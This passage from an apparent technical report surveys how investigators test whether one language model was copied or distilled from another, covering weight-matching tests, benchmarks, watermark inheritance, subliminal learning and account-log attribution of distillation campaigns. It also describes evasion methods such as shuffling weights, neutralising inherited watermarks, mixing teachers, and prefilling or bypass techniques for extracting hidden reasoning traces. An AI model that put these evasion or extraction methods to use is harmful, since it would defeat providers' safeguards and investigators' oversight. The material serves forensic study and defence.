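3. The investigator checks whether the two pairings agree.

Suppose the evader has put four units in the order 3, 1, 4, 2. Matching the units by their gate numbers and matching them by their up numbers should both recover that order. If the models are unrelated, the two matchings would agree only by chance.

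The result is no longer an exact p-value, but it behaved like one for the 141 unrelated pairs. Every related pair was again below $10^{-307}$. The test also identified the rotated and rescaled models that HuRef had failed to identify. To check for false positives, Zhu and colleagues trained two models on the same data from different random weights. The results at four points in training ranged from 0.03 to 0.81, so similar training alone did not produce a match.

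The investigator can also compare individual layers. Meta had said it made Llama 3.2 3B by pruning Llama 3.1 8B. The test matched all 28 layers of the smaller model to layers of the larger one, and layers 11, 17, 23 and 29 of the larger model had no counterpart.

A positive result doesn't show whether one model descends from the other or both descend from a third. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) looks for more specific evidence of a parent and child. The method measures how fine-tuning changed the weights and uses test inputs to measure how fine-tuning changed what the model knows. It then checks whether, roughly, the parent's knowledge plus the change from fine-tuning gives the child's. Shang, Li and colleagues report reliable results for language models, image generators and classifiers,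 including against several kinds of evasion.

### LeaFBench

LeaFBench, a benchmark by Shao and colleagues, can be used to compare several methods on the same models. It has 149 model instances built from seven base models, covering 13 categories from fine-tuning to system prompt changes. In each test, a method must decide whether one of the 149 derives from a given source model, which gives 1,937 pairs in all.

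| Method | What it compares | AUROC | True positive rate at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDF | Spread of the weights in each layer | 0.995 | 99.2% |
| HuRef | Products of weight matrices | 0.994 | 94.3% |
| REEF | Internal responses | 0.896 | 63.4% |
| Gradient | How the weights would change in training | 0.798 | 37.4% |
| TRAP | Answers to specially built questions | 0.712 | 22.7% |
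| Model Equality Testing | Distributions of answers | 0.654 | 35.6% |
| LLMmap | Answers to eight questions | 0.632 | 25.3% |
| SEF | Average meaning of the answers | 0.581 | 28.2% |

The first four methods need the weights, and the other four use only the model's answers. The gap between the two groups is large, but the benchmark exaggerates it. In 84 of the 149 instances, the weights are identical to those of a model already in the benchmark, and only the prompt, the sampling settings or something else outside the model has changed. These instances are easy to match by comparing weights. TRAP and Model Equality Testing are also at a disadvantage because they test for exact copies. The weight-based methods also did well on models with altered weights. HuRef's AUROC was 0.984 for fine-tuned models and 0.985 for merged ones.

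The weight-based methods were also quick. PDF, HuRef and REEF each took less than a minute to compare a small group of models, while TRAP took about three hours.

*A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) tested HuRef and REEF on 48 models derived from six families, and both got a perfect score. But the test only required ranking the correct base model first, which REEF can do even if unrelated models also score fairly high. An accusation requires a score threshold that unrelated models seldom reach.

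### What each method survives

LeaFBench didn't include deliberate rearrangement of the weights. The table combines results from the studies by Zhang, Wang, Zhu and their colleagues. Scores in different columns aren't directly comparable, so the last row gives the scores of unrelated models.

| Change | HuRef | GhostSpec | REEF | Matching hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long further training (Llemma) | 0.23 | 0.95 | 0.996 | Detected |
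| Pruning to 1.3 billion weights | 0.35 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 23 of 24 layers matched |
| Merging weights | Above 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.94–0.96 | Not tested |
| Shuffling | 0.19–0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 | Detected |
| Rotating and rescaling | 0.03–0.16 | Not tested | Not tested | Detected |
| Retraining one layer | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Detected |
| *Unrelated models* | −0.01 to 0.13 | 0 to 0.50 | 0.24 on average, but up to 0.83 | No match |

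HuRef's score of 0.23 for Llemma is low, but higher than its score for any unrelated model in Zhu and colleagues' comparison. The terms HuRef compares should not change when shuffling the weights leaves the model's output the same, yet after shuffling, Llama 2 scored 0.19 while Mistral and Qwen scored above 0.98. Llama 2's weights may have been shuffled in a way that HuRef wasn't designed for.

For the retraining test, Zhu and colleagues replaced the block of hidden units in one layer of Vicuna with a new block, twice as wide and with random weights, and trained it to imitate the old one. They did this separately for each of the 32 layers, and the test detected the link every time. The weakest result was about 1 in $10^{26}$, for a layer where the new block had imitated the old one badly. They retrained only one layer at a time, so an evader who replaced them all might hide the link better.

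### Llama3-V and Pangu

In the Llama3-V dispute of 2024, similar weights alone would not have proved copying. Both Llama3-V and MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 openly used Meta's Llama 3 8B as their language model, so many of their weights would have matched even if neither team had copied the other.

The useful evidence came from what the MiniCPM team had added. Critics reported that Llama3-V's weights ran in MiniCPM's software once someone had renamed the variables, and that the model behaved like MiniCPM's with random noise added to the weights. Llama3-V could also read ancient Chinese characters from bamboo strips, which the MiniCPM team had trained its own model to do using unpublished data, and the two models made similar mistakes. Adding noise does little to hide copied weights. If the noise vector is a tenth as long as the weight vector, the cosine similarity between the original and noisy weights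 is still $1/\sqrt{1 + 0.1^2}$, or about 0.995.

The dispute over Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE was much less clear. In July 2025 a group calling itself HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had built the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group used the method that Shao and colleagues call PDF. For each layer, the investigator calculates the standard deviation of the numbers in each attention matrix, then checks whether these values rise and fall across the layers in the same way in both models. The group reported a correlation of 0.927 between the two models.

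Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim. It said it had not made Pangu by further training another company's model and had followed the licences for the open-source code it used. Critics of the test said it also gave high correlations for models with no known connection.

This criticism is plausible, because two curves can match just by having a similar shape. If the standard deviations in four layers are 1, 2, 3 and 4 in one model and 2, 3, 5 and 6 in another, the correlation is 0.99, even though the models share only a rise in values with depth. Developers who use similar designs and training methods could easily produce similar curves. PDF's excellent results on LeaFBench don't rule this out, because the benchmark has only seven base models and therefore few unrelated families to compare. PDF also separated related from unrelated models less well than HuRef did, by the benchmark's measure.

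Shao and colleagues refer to the case without naming Huawei and cite a second study that also suggests a link to Qwen. The second study's method, MDIR, tries to reconstruct the transformation that would turn one model's weights into the other's and calculates a p-value. A match found this way would be much stronger evidence than a correlation between standard deviations, because it would have to account for the individual weights.

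### What evasion costs

Shuffling, rotating and rescaling a model's weights takes no training data and little computing power, and the altered model gives the same answers. An evader can easily use these changes to defeat plain cosine similarity, HuRef and the simpler tests of Zhu and colleagues. PDF is probably just as easy to defeat, because doubling the query matrix and halving the key matrix in selected layers alters the standard deviations it uses but leaves the model's output unchanged.

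Removing the evidence by training takes much more computation and can damage the model. Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA with an added penalty for staying similar to the original weights, and the model's performance fell quickly as the similarity dropped. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to produce different internal responses, which left it unusable. Ordinary further training does less damage, but it may not hide the link even on a huge scale. Training Code Llama on an extra 500 billion tokens took about 25,000 hours of processor time, according to Zhang and colleagues, and REEF still gave the model a score of 0.995.

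None of the attacks in these studies defeated the matching of hidden units while keeping the model useful. But Zhu and colleagues designed both the test and the attacks on it, and they say they can't list every change that preserves a model's output. Training the whole model specifically to confuse the matching would be a stronger attack.

The simplest defence is to keep the weights private, which rules out all of these comparisons unless a court or a contract gives the investigator access. As a partial solution, Zeng and colleagues proposed that each developer publish a picture of a dog generated from its model's invariant terms. Similar dogs would indicate a shared base model. A cryptographic proof would show that the developer had made the picture correctly, without revealing the weights. In a trial, 72 people judged such pictures with 94.7% accuracy. However, the scheme requires a developer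 with something to hide to agree to take part.

### Distillation into new weights

An evader can also avoid copying the weights by training a new model (the student), from random weights, on the answers of the source model (the teacher). Zhu and colleagues count the student as independent of the teacher. Shuffling the teacher's hidden units doesn't change its answers, so it wouldn't change a student trained on those answers. The student's weights therefore contain no information about the order of the teacher's units, which is what the shuffling test is designed to detect.

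The retrained layers in Vicuna also began from random weights, but each new block learned to reproduce the exact output of one block inside the model while the surrounding layers stayed fixed. A student model trained only on finished answers is much less constrained in how it computes them.

Many "distilled" models start from another model's weights, so the name can be misleading. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, for example, is a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on answers from its own R1. HuRef perfectly separated the distilled models in LeaFBench from unrelated ones, but the lineage it found was from their base models. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the base model is Qwen, so the result provides no evidence of the link to R1.

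REEF may respond to distillation as well as to lineage. FuseLLM started from Llama 2 7B and learned from the output probabilities of two other models, OpenLLaMA and MPT. Its REEF scores against those two were 0.67 and 0.62, well above the average of 0.24 for unrelated models. Zhang and colleagues count this as a success because FuseLLM did draw on both models, but it would be a false positive for a lineage claim.

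## Testing whether a model was trained on another's outputs

A student model trained from random weights shares no weights with its teacher, so an investigator has to look for the teacher's influence in the student's outputs. This is weaker evidence than a match between weights, because two models can produce similar text for innocent reasons. A developer who expects an accusation can also make the link harder to detect by changing the teacher's answers before training on them.

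### What a student can inherit

In the most common kind of distillation, training makes the student more likely to give the teacher's answers $r_i$ to a set of questions $q_i$. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) gives the quantity that this training minimises:

$$L = -\sum_i \sum_t \log P_S\left(r_i^{(t)} \mid q_i, r_i^{(<t)}\right)$$

Here $P_S$ is the student's probability for token $t$ of the answer, given the question and the earlier tokens. The formula gives a stock phrase like "certainly" the same weight as the result of a calculation. A student that learns to solve problems from the teacher's answers is therefore also trained to reproduce the teacher's phrasing, layout and reasoning habits. It can also learn the teacher's mistakes and even the teacher's name.

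*Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) found that student models copied the long-winded form of a teacher's reasoning but not the teacher's ability to reason more on problems that need it. An investigator is therefore likely to find more evidence in a student's wording than in how much it reasons about each problem.

All of these traits can also arise without distillation:

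| Shared trait | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|
| Phrasing | Both models trained on web pages that contain chatbot answers |
| Headings and lists | Both trained on the same web guides, or both developers rewarded tidy answers |
| Reasoning habits | Both learned from the same published solutions |
| Errors | Both learned from the same faulty web page |
| A name | The web contains many conversations in which a chatbot introduces itself |

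Liu and colleagues call this problem "independent similarity". Control models trained on similar data help less here than in a test for lineage, because much of the web's text now comes from a few popular chatbots and the controls may have been trained on it too.

### Looking for a teacher's grammar

In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) tried to identify which of five open-weight models had taught a student model, GPT-2. The candidate teachers were two sizes of Llama 3, two Mistral models and Gemma 2. The researchers trained copies of GPT-2 on each teacher's summaries, answers to questions and responses to general instructions.

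The obvious ways to identify a student model's teacher failed. Measuring how similar the student's texts were to each teacher's gave an AUROC of about 0.52, barely better than guessing. The probabilities that teachers assigned to the student's texts were no more reliable. Gemma, for example, assigned low probabilities to summaries by its own student.

Sentence structure was a better clue to which teacher a student model had learned from. Wadhwa and colleagues replaced each word with its part of speech, so that "the final answer is" became "determiner, adjective, noun, verb". They found the 50 most common four-word patterns in the teachers' writing and trained a simple classifier to recognise each teacher from them. On the students' texts, the classifier identified the right teacher about 50% to 70% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 20% for guessing.

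That is too inaccurate for an accusation, and a real case would probably be harder. GPT-2 dates from 2019, so its original training data contained almost no chatbot text. A current model may have learned patterns from several chatbots before its developer distilled anything. The test is also closed-set, meaning it can only choose among the candidate models it is given.

### Asking a model who it is

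A model trained on another model's outputs may identify itself as that model. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*. They started with 50 questions about a model's identity, and software repeatedly reworded them to get past the model's standard reply. A second model judged whether the answers contradicted the known facts. DeepSeek-V3 claimed to be another known model in 25% of attempts. The figure fell to 7% when the researchers counted only cases where the question contained no identifying words, so many of the other false claims may have come from hints in the questions.

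Lee and colleagues also compared base models, which have had only their initial training, with the chat versions that developers make from them. Qwen2.5-72B gave a false identity in 21% of attempts as a base model and 0% as a chat model. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 29% and 8%. The researchers concluded that base models show more distillation. But a chat model starts from the base model's weights, so it shares that model's training history. A simpler explanation is that the extra training taught it to give the right name. A model that gives the right name could therefore still have been trained on a rival's outputs.

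A model calling itself by another model's name is also poor evidence of distillation. *Did Claude Opus 4.8 distill Alibaba's Qwen?* collects forum reports that Claude called itself Qwen when people asked in Chinese. One user got this answer through Anthropic's official API, while another got the right name by asking in English. Forum posts are weak evidence, but they suggest that the name a model gives can depend on the language of the question. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has called itself Claude, which is likewise poor evidence that it was distilled from Claude.

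The second test by Lee and colleagues used a language model to rate how closely each model's answers resembled GPT-4o's, on a scale from 1 to 5. An earlier GPT-4o scored 4.24, Qwen-Max 4.17, DeepSeek-V3 4.10, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 3.74 and Llama 3.1 70B 3.63. Training a small Qwen model on the evaluation data raised its score on one set of questions from 3.55 to 4.22 between the first and third passes, so imitation affects the score. Other things probably affect it too, since two good models may solve a mathematics problem by the same standard method.

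### Comparing a model with its earlier version

An investigator can reduce the effect of older shared data by looking only at what changed between two versions of a model. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, measure how much better the new version predicts each candidate teacher's answers than the old version did. If $\ell_S$ is the suspect's average loss per token (the negative log-probability) and $\ell_R$ is the older reference model's, the score for an answer $y$ to question $x$ is

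$$f = \ell_R(x, y) - \ell_S(x, y)$$

Suppose the suspect has a loss of 1.2 on teacher A's answers and 0.9 on teacher B's, while the older version had losses of 1.5 and 1.0. The suspect has improved by 0.3 on A's answers and only 0.1 on B's, which points to A, even though the suspect's loss is lower on B's answers.

The researchers trained four small models on answers from three teacher models, using two sets of questions, and kept the 19 resulting students that had improved. Their method picked the right teacher from four candidates for all 19. A test using only the student's probabilities picked the right teacher for 29% of the students taught by Llama 3.3 70B and for none of those taught by the other two. In a separate run, 32 training examples were enough for the method to identify each of the three teachers.

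The p-values in this experiment were as low as $4 \times 10^{-121}$, which is the chance of guessing the right teacher out of four on all 200 questions. However, the null hypothesis was that the candidates' ranking is random, so the p-value doesn't rule out that a model improved most on GPT's answers because its developer added fresh web data full of GPT text.

Rawat and colleagues also tested the method on seven public models whose developers had openly trained them on outputs from DeepSeek-R1. The method picked R1 from ten candidates every time. But when the researchers used only R1's final answers, without its reasoning, the method got none right. This is a serious limitation, because many providers hide their models' reasoning or show only a summary.

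The test also requires the probabilities that the suspect model assigns to text the investigator supplies, which few commercial services provide. It needs a suitable older version of the model as a reference, too. When GPT-OSS was the teacher and the students were based on the chat version of Llama 3.2 3B, using the base version as the reference cut accuracy from 100% to 0%.

### When the teacher may not be on the list

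An investigator seldom knows whether the true teacher is among the candidates. Rawat and colleagues therefore added a rule that the test names a teacher only if the leading candidate beats the runner-up by more than a set margin and the same candidate wins on both sets of questions. They set the margin using students whose teachers they knew, then tried the rule on students they had left out. They also removed the true teacher from the list to see whether the test would wrongly name another model.

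| True teacher | Students correctly traced | Wrong accusations, margin set with the same teachers | Wrong accusations, margin set with other teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

The last column comes closest to the case where the investigator has never studied a student of the suspected teacher. Llama was hard to detect as a teacher because it leaves a weaker signal than the two teachers that write out their reasoning. A margin low enough to detect Llama's students is too low for students of the other two.

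The rule traced six of the seven public models to R1 and produced no wrong accusations after the researchers removed R1. Seven cases are too few to establish a low false positive rate, since a test with a 35% false positive rate would still produce no wrong accusations in seven cases about once in 20 tries. Every model in these experiments also had a teacher, so the results don't give a false positive rate for developers who distilled nothing.

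### Three disputed models

Rawat and colleagues then applied the method to three models whose training history is unclear. For Alibaba's QwQ-32B, the best match was DeepSeek-R1, by a wide margin. The dates fit, because R1 came out in January 2025, after QwQ-32B's preview but before its final version. This case has the best evidence of the three because the preview is a natural reference model.

For DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o1 and the QwQ preview ranked near the top. The researchers added a second test based on o1's frequent use of unusual Unicode characters. They compared how well a model predicted o1's text with those characters intact and with the characters replaced by plain codes. The gap was 0.057 to 0.073 for four students they had trained on o1's answers, and at most 0.037 for nine other models. R1's gap was 0.94, more than ten times larger than those of the known students. This suggests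 that something else contributed, perhaps the use of a much older and smaller DeepSeek model as the reference.

The third case was OpenAI's open-weight model, GPT-OSS-120B. R1 and the QwQ preview ranked first among the candidate teachers, but the reference model was GPT-2 XL, which the researchers considered unsuitable. They treat all three results as preliminary, partly because the candidate teachers may have learned from one another. Independent replication would be especially useful because one of the researchers works at OpenAI, which has publicly accused DeepSeek of distillation.

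### Comparing Kimi K3 with Claude and GPT

In August 2026 a team including Alexander Panfilov and Joachim Schaeffer compared Kimi K3 with American models in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*. They placed the first 1% of Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning about a question at the start of Kimi's reasoning and let Kimi continue. This opening was usually fewer than ten tokens long in the published examples. As a control, Kimi answered the same questions without it.

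The researchers then compared the first 100 tokens of Kimi's visible answers with Claude's, counting shared words and short phrases. In six of the examples, Kimi's best answer with the borrowed opening had an overlap score of 0.37 to 0.50, compared with 0.14 to 0.27 for its best control answer. On a probability puzzle about umbrellas, Claude's answer and Kimi's answer with the borrowed opening both began with the heading "Setting Up the Markov Chain", while the control answer had no heading.

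A few words of Claude's reasoning therefore made Kimi write more like Claude. Training on similar reasoning could explain this, but so could a general change in style. Without those opening words, Kimi reasoned in clipped fragments. Any opening in full sentences might have switched it to a more conventional style, which would overlap more with Claude's.

Tests on other models help separate these explanations. Thairath Online's *Researchers Penetrate AI Thought Processes* (2026) reports that the team used 90 questions and found Kimi K3 notably similar to both Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but DeepSeek's model and Inkling, from the American company Thinking Machines, were not. According to The Stack's *Stolen valor*, the research also implicated GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. These differences suggest that the openings don't affect all models in the same way. But Kimi may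 be more likely than the others to continue in whatever style it is given, which would also explain why it resembled models from two rival companies. Schaeffer told The Stack that there was "no proof" of distillation, though the results were consistent with it.

### Watermarks that pass to the student

A provider can make distillation easier to detect by watermarking its answers, because a student trained on them may become more likely to use the same words. Tom Sander, Pierre Fernandez and colleagues called this effect "radioactivity" in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024). They found that training on another model's text is hard to detect in realistic conditions unless the text is watermarked, in which case they could detect it with high confidence. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), a thesis that includes this research, reports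 p-values below 1 in 100,000 when only 5% of the training text was watermarked.

The student's signal can be far too weak to see in a single answer. Suppose that a green list covers a quarter of the vocabulary, and that a student picks green words 26% of the time instead of 25%. If $\varepsilon$ is this excess, $\gamma$ is the share of words on the list and $n$ is the number of tokens, the expected z-score is

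$$z = \varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{n}{\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

$z$ is 0.7 with 1,000 tokens, 2.3 with 10,000, and 7.3 with 100,000 (about 75,000 words). An investigator who can query the student can easily collect that much text.

This formula assumes the tokens are independent. If a model writes "in the United States" 500 times, one chance match with the key may be counted as 500 hits. The investigator should count each repeated combination only once and run the test with many random keys. If those keys also give high scores, the test is flawed.

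A reliable match doesn't prove that the developer set out to copy the teacher model, because customers publish watermarked answers and the developer may have collected them from the web. Watermarked text can be enough to produce a match when it makes up only 5% of the training text, so this explanation will become more common as watermarked text spreads. The strength of the signal may also vary between types of watermark, so results for one type don't establish how well the test would work for another.

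### Removing the inherited watermark

In 2025 Leyi Pan and colleagues tested whether a developer could learn from a watermarked teacher without inheriting the watermark. They tried three methods:

- **Ordinary paraphrasing:** another model rewords the teacher's answers before training.
- **Targeted paraphrasing:** the developer first estimates which words the watermark favours, then steers the paraphraser away from them.
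- **Neutralisation:** the developer trains on the original answers, then lowers the student's probabilities for the favoured words whenever it writes.

Targeted paraphrasing and neutralisation both removed the inherited watermark thoroughly, across several pairs of models and watermarking schemes. Neutralisation also kept what the student had learned from the teacher and needed little extra computation. An evader would probably prefer it, because rewording a large training set costs money and can introduce errors.

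Neutralisation happens when the student generates text, so it works only while the developer controls the software that runs the student. If the developer releases the weights, an investigator can run the student without neutralisation and test for the watermark again. Targeted paraphrasing does not have this weakness, because the student is never trained on the original wording.

### Fingerprints designed for distillation

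Ordinary watermarks are designed to identify the teacher's own text, and any effect on a student is incidental. In 2026, Yixuan Even Xu and colleagues proposed antidistillation fingerprinting, a signal designed for the student. The provider uses a stand-in model to estimate how training on each possible token would change a student, then favours the tokens that should make the signal easiest to detect after training. The researchers reported stronger detection than with ordinary watermarks for a similar loss of answer quality, even when they didn't know the student's design.

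This makes the fingerprint more likely to survive ordinary distillation, but it may not survive a paraphraser, which replaces many of the tokens the provider chose. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* alters the teacher's reasoning more deeply by having the provider rewrite it before anyone can train on it. A signal in the order or content of the reasoning steps would probably be harder to remove by paraphrasing than one in the choice of words, but that is a conjecture.

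### Subliminal learning

Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues showed in 2025 that a student model can acquire a trait from text that seems unrelated to it. They instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then filtered the lists and trained a copy of the original model on them. This student named the owl as its favourite animal on about 60% of questions, up from about 12%. The researchers called this "subliminal learning".

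A simplified calculation shows why this can happen. Suppose that teacher and student start with the same weights, and a small change $\Delta$ gives the teacher its trait. Let the matrix $J$ describe how the model's output for some input responds to each weight. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J\Delta$. One small training step to reduce this difference changes the student's weights by $\eta J^\top J \Delta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. To see whether this moves the student towards the teacher, multiply it by $\Delta$:

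$$\Delta^\top\left(\eta J^\top J \Delta\right) = \eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

The result is never negative, so the step can't move the student away from the teacher's trait, whatever the input is about. A student that started from different weights would have a different $J$, so the result could be positive or negative.

The experiments fit this explanation. Traits passed reliably between copies of the same base model but mostly failed to pass between different ones. A company that distils a provider's model normally starts from its own base model or an open-weight one, so the provider can't count on subliminal learning to mark the distilled model. If a trait did pass through unrelated data, it would suggest that the two models share a base, which is closer to a claim about lineage than about training on outputs.

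*Model self identification could be subliminally transferred* describes an experiment that trained student models on answers to 1,000 everyday prompts from Claude, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models. The experimenters removed about 1.2% of the examples, mostly because they mentioned AI or a model's identity. They used answers by people as a control because any further training might change how a model identifies itself. They argue that a student can pick up its teacher's identity even after this filtering, depending partly on how much its base model has already learned about Claude. The student may associate Claude's style with its name, which wouldn't require shared weights. However, a Qwen model that the experimenters had tuned to identify as Claude did not adopt Claude's positions on sensitive questions about China.

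### How well evasion works

A developer who wants to hide a teacher has several options, and researchers have measured only some of them.

| Evasion | Measured | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase the teacher's answers | Targeted paraphrasing removes inherited watermarks | Its effect on passive tests |
| Give the teacher unusual style instructions | Accuracy fell from 100% to 50% for one teacher | The effect with other teachers |
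| Mix several teachers | A watermark in 5% of the training text is still detectable | Whether passive tests can name any of the teachers |
| Train through an intermediate student | Nothing direct | How much of the first teacher's signal remains |
| Train further with reinforcement learning | Nothing direct | Whether it erases the teacher's style |

**Paraphrasing** clearly affects watermarks, but Rawat and colleagues leave open how it would affect their test. If model A writes the answers and model B rewords them, the test might identify A, B or neither. As with a single paraphrased text, some of A's influence would probably survive, but the evidence for B could be stronger.

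Giving the teacher model style instructions is an easier way to hide the link. Rawat and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B to answer in a specialised format for mathematics and trained four student models on its answers. Their test identified the teacher for only two of the four. It identified the teacher for three when they put examples of the student's writing before each candidate teacher's answers.

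**Mixing teachers** could defeat the same test, because its rule depends on the gap between the top two candidates. If a student learned equally from GPT and Claude, both might score highly with almost no gap between them, and the test would then report no teacher. A watermark test avoids this problem by checking for each provider's key separately. But if mixing cut the student's excess of green words to a third, the investigator would need nine times as much text to reach the same z-score.

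A developer could put an **intermediate student** between the original teacher and the final model by training one model on Claude's answers, then training a second on the first model's answers. A test could correctly identify the intermediate model as the second model's teacher, but the investigator would still miss Claude without tracing the intermediate model too, and the developer might never release it. The unclear results for GPT-OSS, whose best matches may have learned from o1, show how hard such chains are to trace.

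**Reinforcement learning** rewards a model for good results instead of for matching a teacher's words. A long period of it could change the student's style, but it could also leave many habits alone, since a student can solve a problem correctly and still use the teacher's headings. Wadhwa and colleagues list further training as something that might weaken their test, but they did not measure its effect. The comparison of base and chat models shows that later training can almost eliminate false claims of identity, which are one kind of evidence.

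A developer can also avoid training on the teacher's wording. *TraceForge* (2026) trains students on reasoning written in the style of their own model family. In one variant, a Qwen model that permits distillation also writes the final answers, so the training data contains no text by Claude or an OpenAI model. The developers report that this variant performs about as well as another version of the method and removes "the provenance question", but measuring the students' performance doesn't establish whether an investigator could trace them. The developers also describe their reasoning traces as "the strongest teacher's content" in a more familiar form, so a teacher could influence a student without writing any of its training data. Wording tests and watermark tests would then have little to detect.

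## Using account records and other outside evidence

The main public accusations of distillation rest largely on records of who used the source model, and much less on tests of the model trained on its answers. A provider can see which accounts sent requests, when they sent them and how their owners paid. These records stay the same even if a developer rewrites the answers before training, which can hide the source model's style.

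An accuser needs more evidence than the logs. They have to link the queries to a particular developer, then show that the developer trained a model on the answers. An accuser who also claims that the model got its abilities from the teacher has to show how much the answers contributed to them. The published evidence is fairly detailed on who sent the queries, patchy on whether the developer trained on the answers, and very limited on how much the answers contributed.

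### Who sent the queries

According to Just Security, Microsoft's security researchers noticed in 2024 that people allegedly connected with DeepSeek were taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. The first detailed public figures came in February 2026, when Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages just under 700 exchanges per account, so many of the accounts may have looked unremarkable on their own.

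Anthropic looked for signs that the same group controlled multiple accounts. The accounts it attributed to DeepSeek had identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. These signs suggest shared control, but they don't identify the group. To identify it, Anthropic used IP addresses, request metadata, details of the servers involved and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same activity.

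Anthropic says the metadata led to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. For MiniMax, it also compared the timing of the queries with the company's public product plans. If the metadata matches are accurate, they are much stronger evidence than the timing, because several developers could want the same kind of data at the same time.

A second report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), followed in September and accused seven Chinese developers.

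| Company | Exchanges in the February report | Exchanges in the September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not accused | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
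| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| SenseTime | Not accused | No count |

*America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that Anthropic accused Alibaba in late June of the "largest known distillation attack" on its models. At its peak, the campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That averages about 850 a day per account, or one every 100 seconds day and night, a rate very few individual users would reach.

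Outsiders can't check these attributions. In February Anthropic wrote that it was publishing "to make the evidence available", but it published only counts and descriptions. The September report lists the domains and an IP address used by a network of fake dating apps, but gives no such details for the distillation campaigns. A company may have good reasons to keep its logs private, since they contain customers' data and evaders could learn from them what to avoid. But keeping them private also prevents an accused company from showing that Anthropic has confused it with someone else.

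OpenAI was more cautious about how much it attributed. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which it published on 30 September, describes an attempt to obtain its models' hidden reasoning. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, an average of only four each. There were 15,000 users by 28 July, when OpenAI stopped the activity.

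OpenAI tied a "core cluster" of this activity to people working on Moonshot's behalf and said it was unclear whether the rest was related. It cited no technical evidence for the link to Moonshot and declined to give more details for security reasons. Leaving the other users unattributed was sensible because prompts like these can also come from people testing a model's security. Outside researchers had reported a similar weakness to OpenAI in August.

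The US government made the broadest accusation. On 8 September, NSA (2026) announced a joint advisory by the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). In NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the agencies say that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

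For DeepSeek and Moonshot, the agencies list the models each company used and the skills it wanted, but don't include the account records behind the lists. Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model. OpenAI would have no log if a company ran it privately, so the agencies presumably had another source for that item. If they took most of the other items from the American companies, the advisory doesn't independently confirm what those companies had already said.

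### Proxies, stolen keys and bought transcripts

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. Developers there often go through proxy services, also known as "transfer stations", which open many accounts and resell access to them. The provider then sees the proxy's accounts, while only the proxy knows which customer sent each request. Other routes leave different gaps:

| Route to the answers | Who appears in the provider's log | What the log leaves out |
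|---|---|---|
| Proxy service | The proxy's accounts | The customer who sent the request |
| Stolen API key | The key's rightful owner | The thief |
| Developer's own shell company | The shell company's accounts | Who owns the company |
| Bought transcripts | The original user | The sale to the developer |

An investigator who treats all the traffic from a proxy as one company's will exaggerate what that company did. In February, Anthropic described a single network with more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts that mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. In September, it found that some accounts it had linked to Alibaba were also carrying requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. The accuracy of the published total for Alibaba therefore depends on how Anthropic separated the customers, which it doesn't describe.

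Cloud platforms and aggregators, which offer many companies' models through one service, cause a similar problem. The agencies say some aggregators automatically obscure information about their users. Another company may still hold the missing records, so the agencies recommend that model providers, cloud platforms and aggregators compare what they have seen.

An accused developer that buys transcripts doesn't need to query the model itself. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought records of conversations with Claude from data vendors. The original users had reached Claude through other apps or routing services, which logged the conversations and sold them. Claude's logs would contain each conversation but nothing linking it to SenseTime, so an investigator would need the vendor's sales records or a copy of the data SenseTime received.

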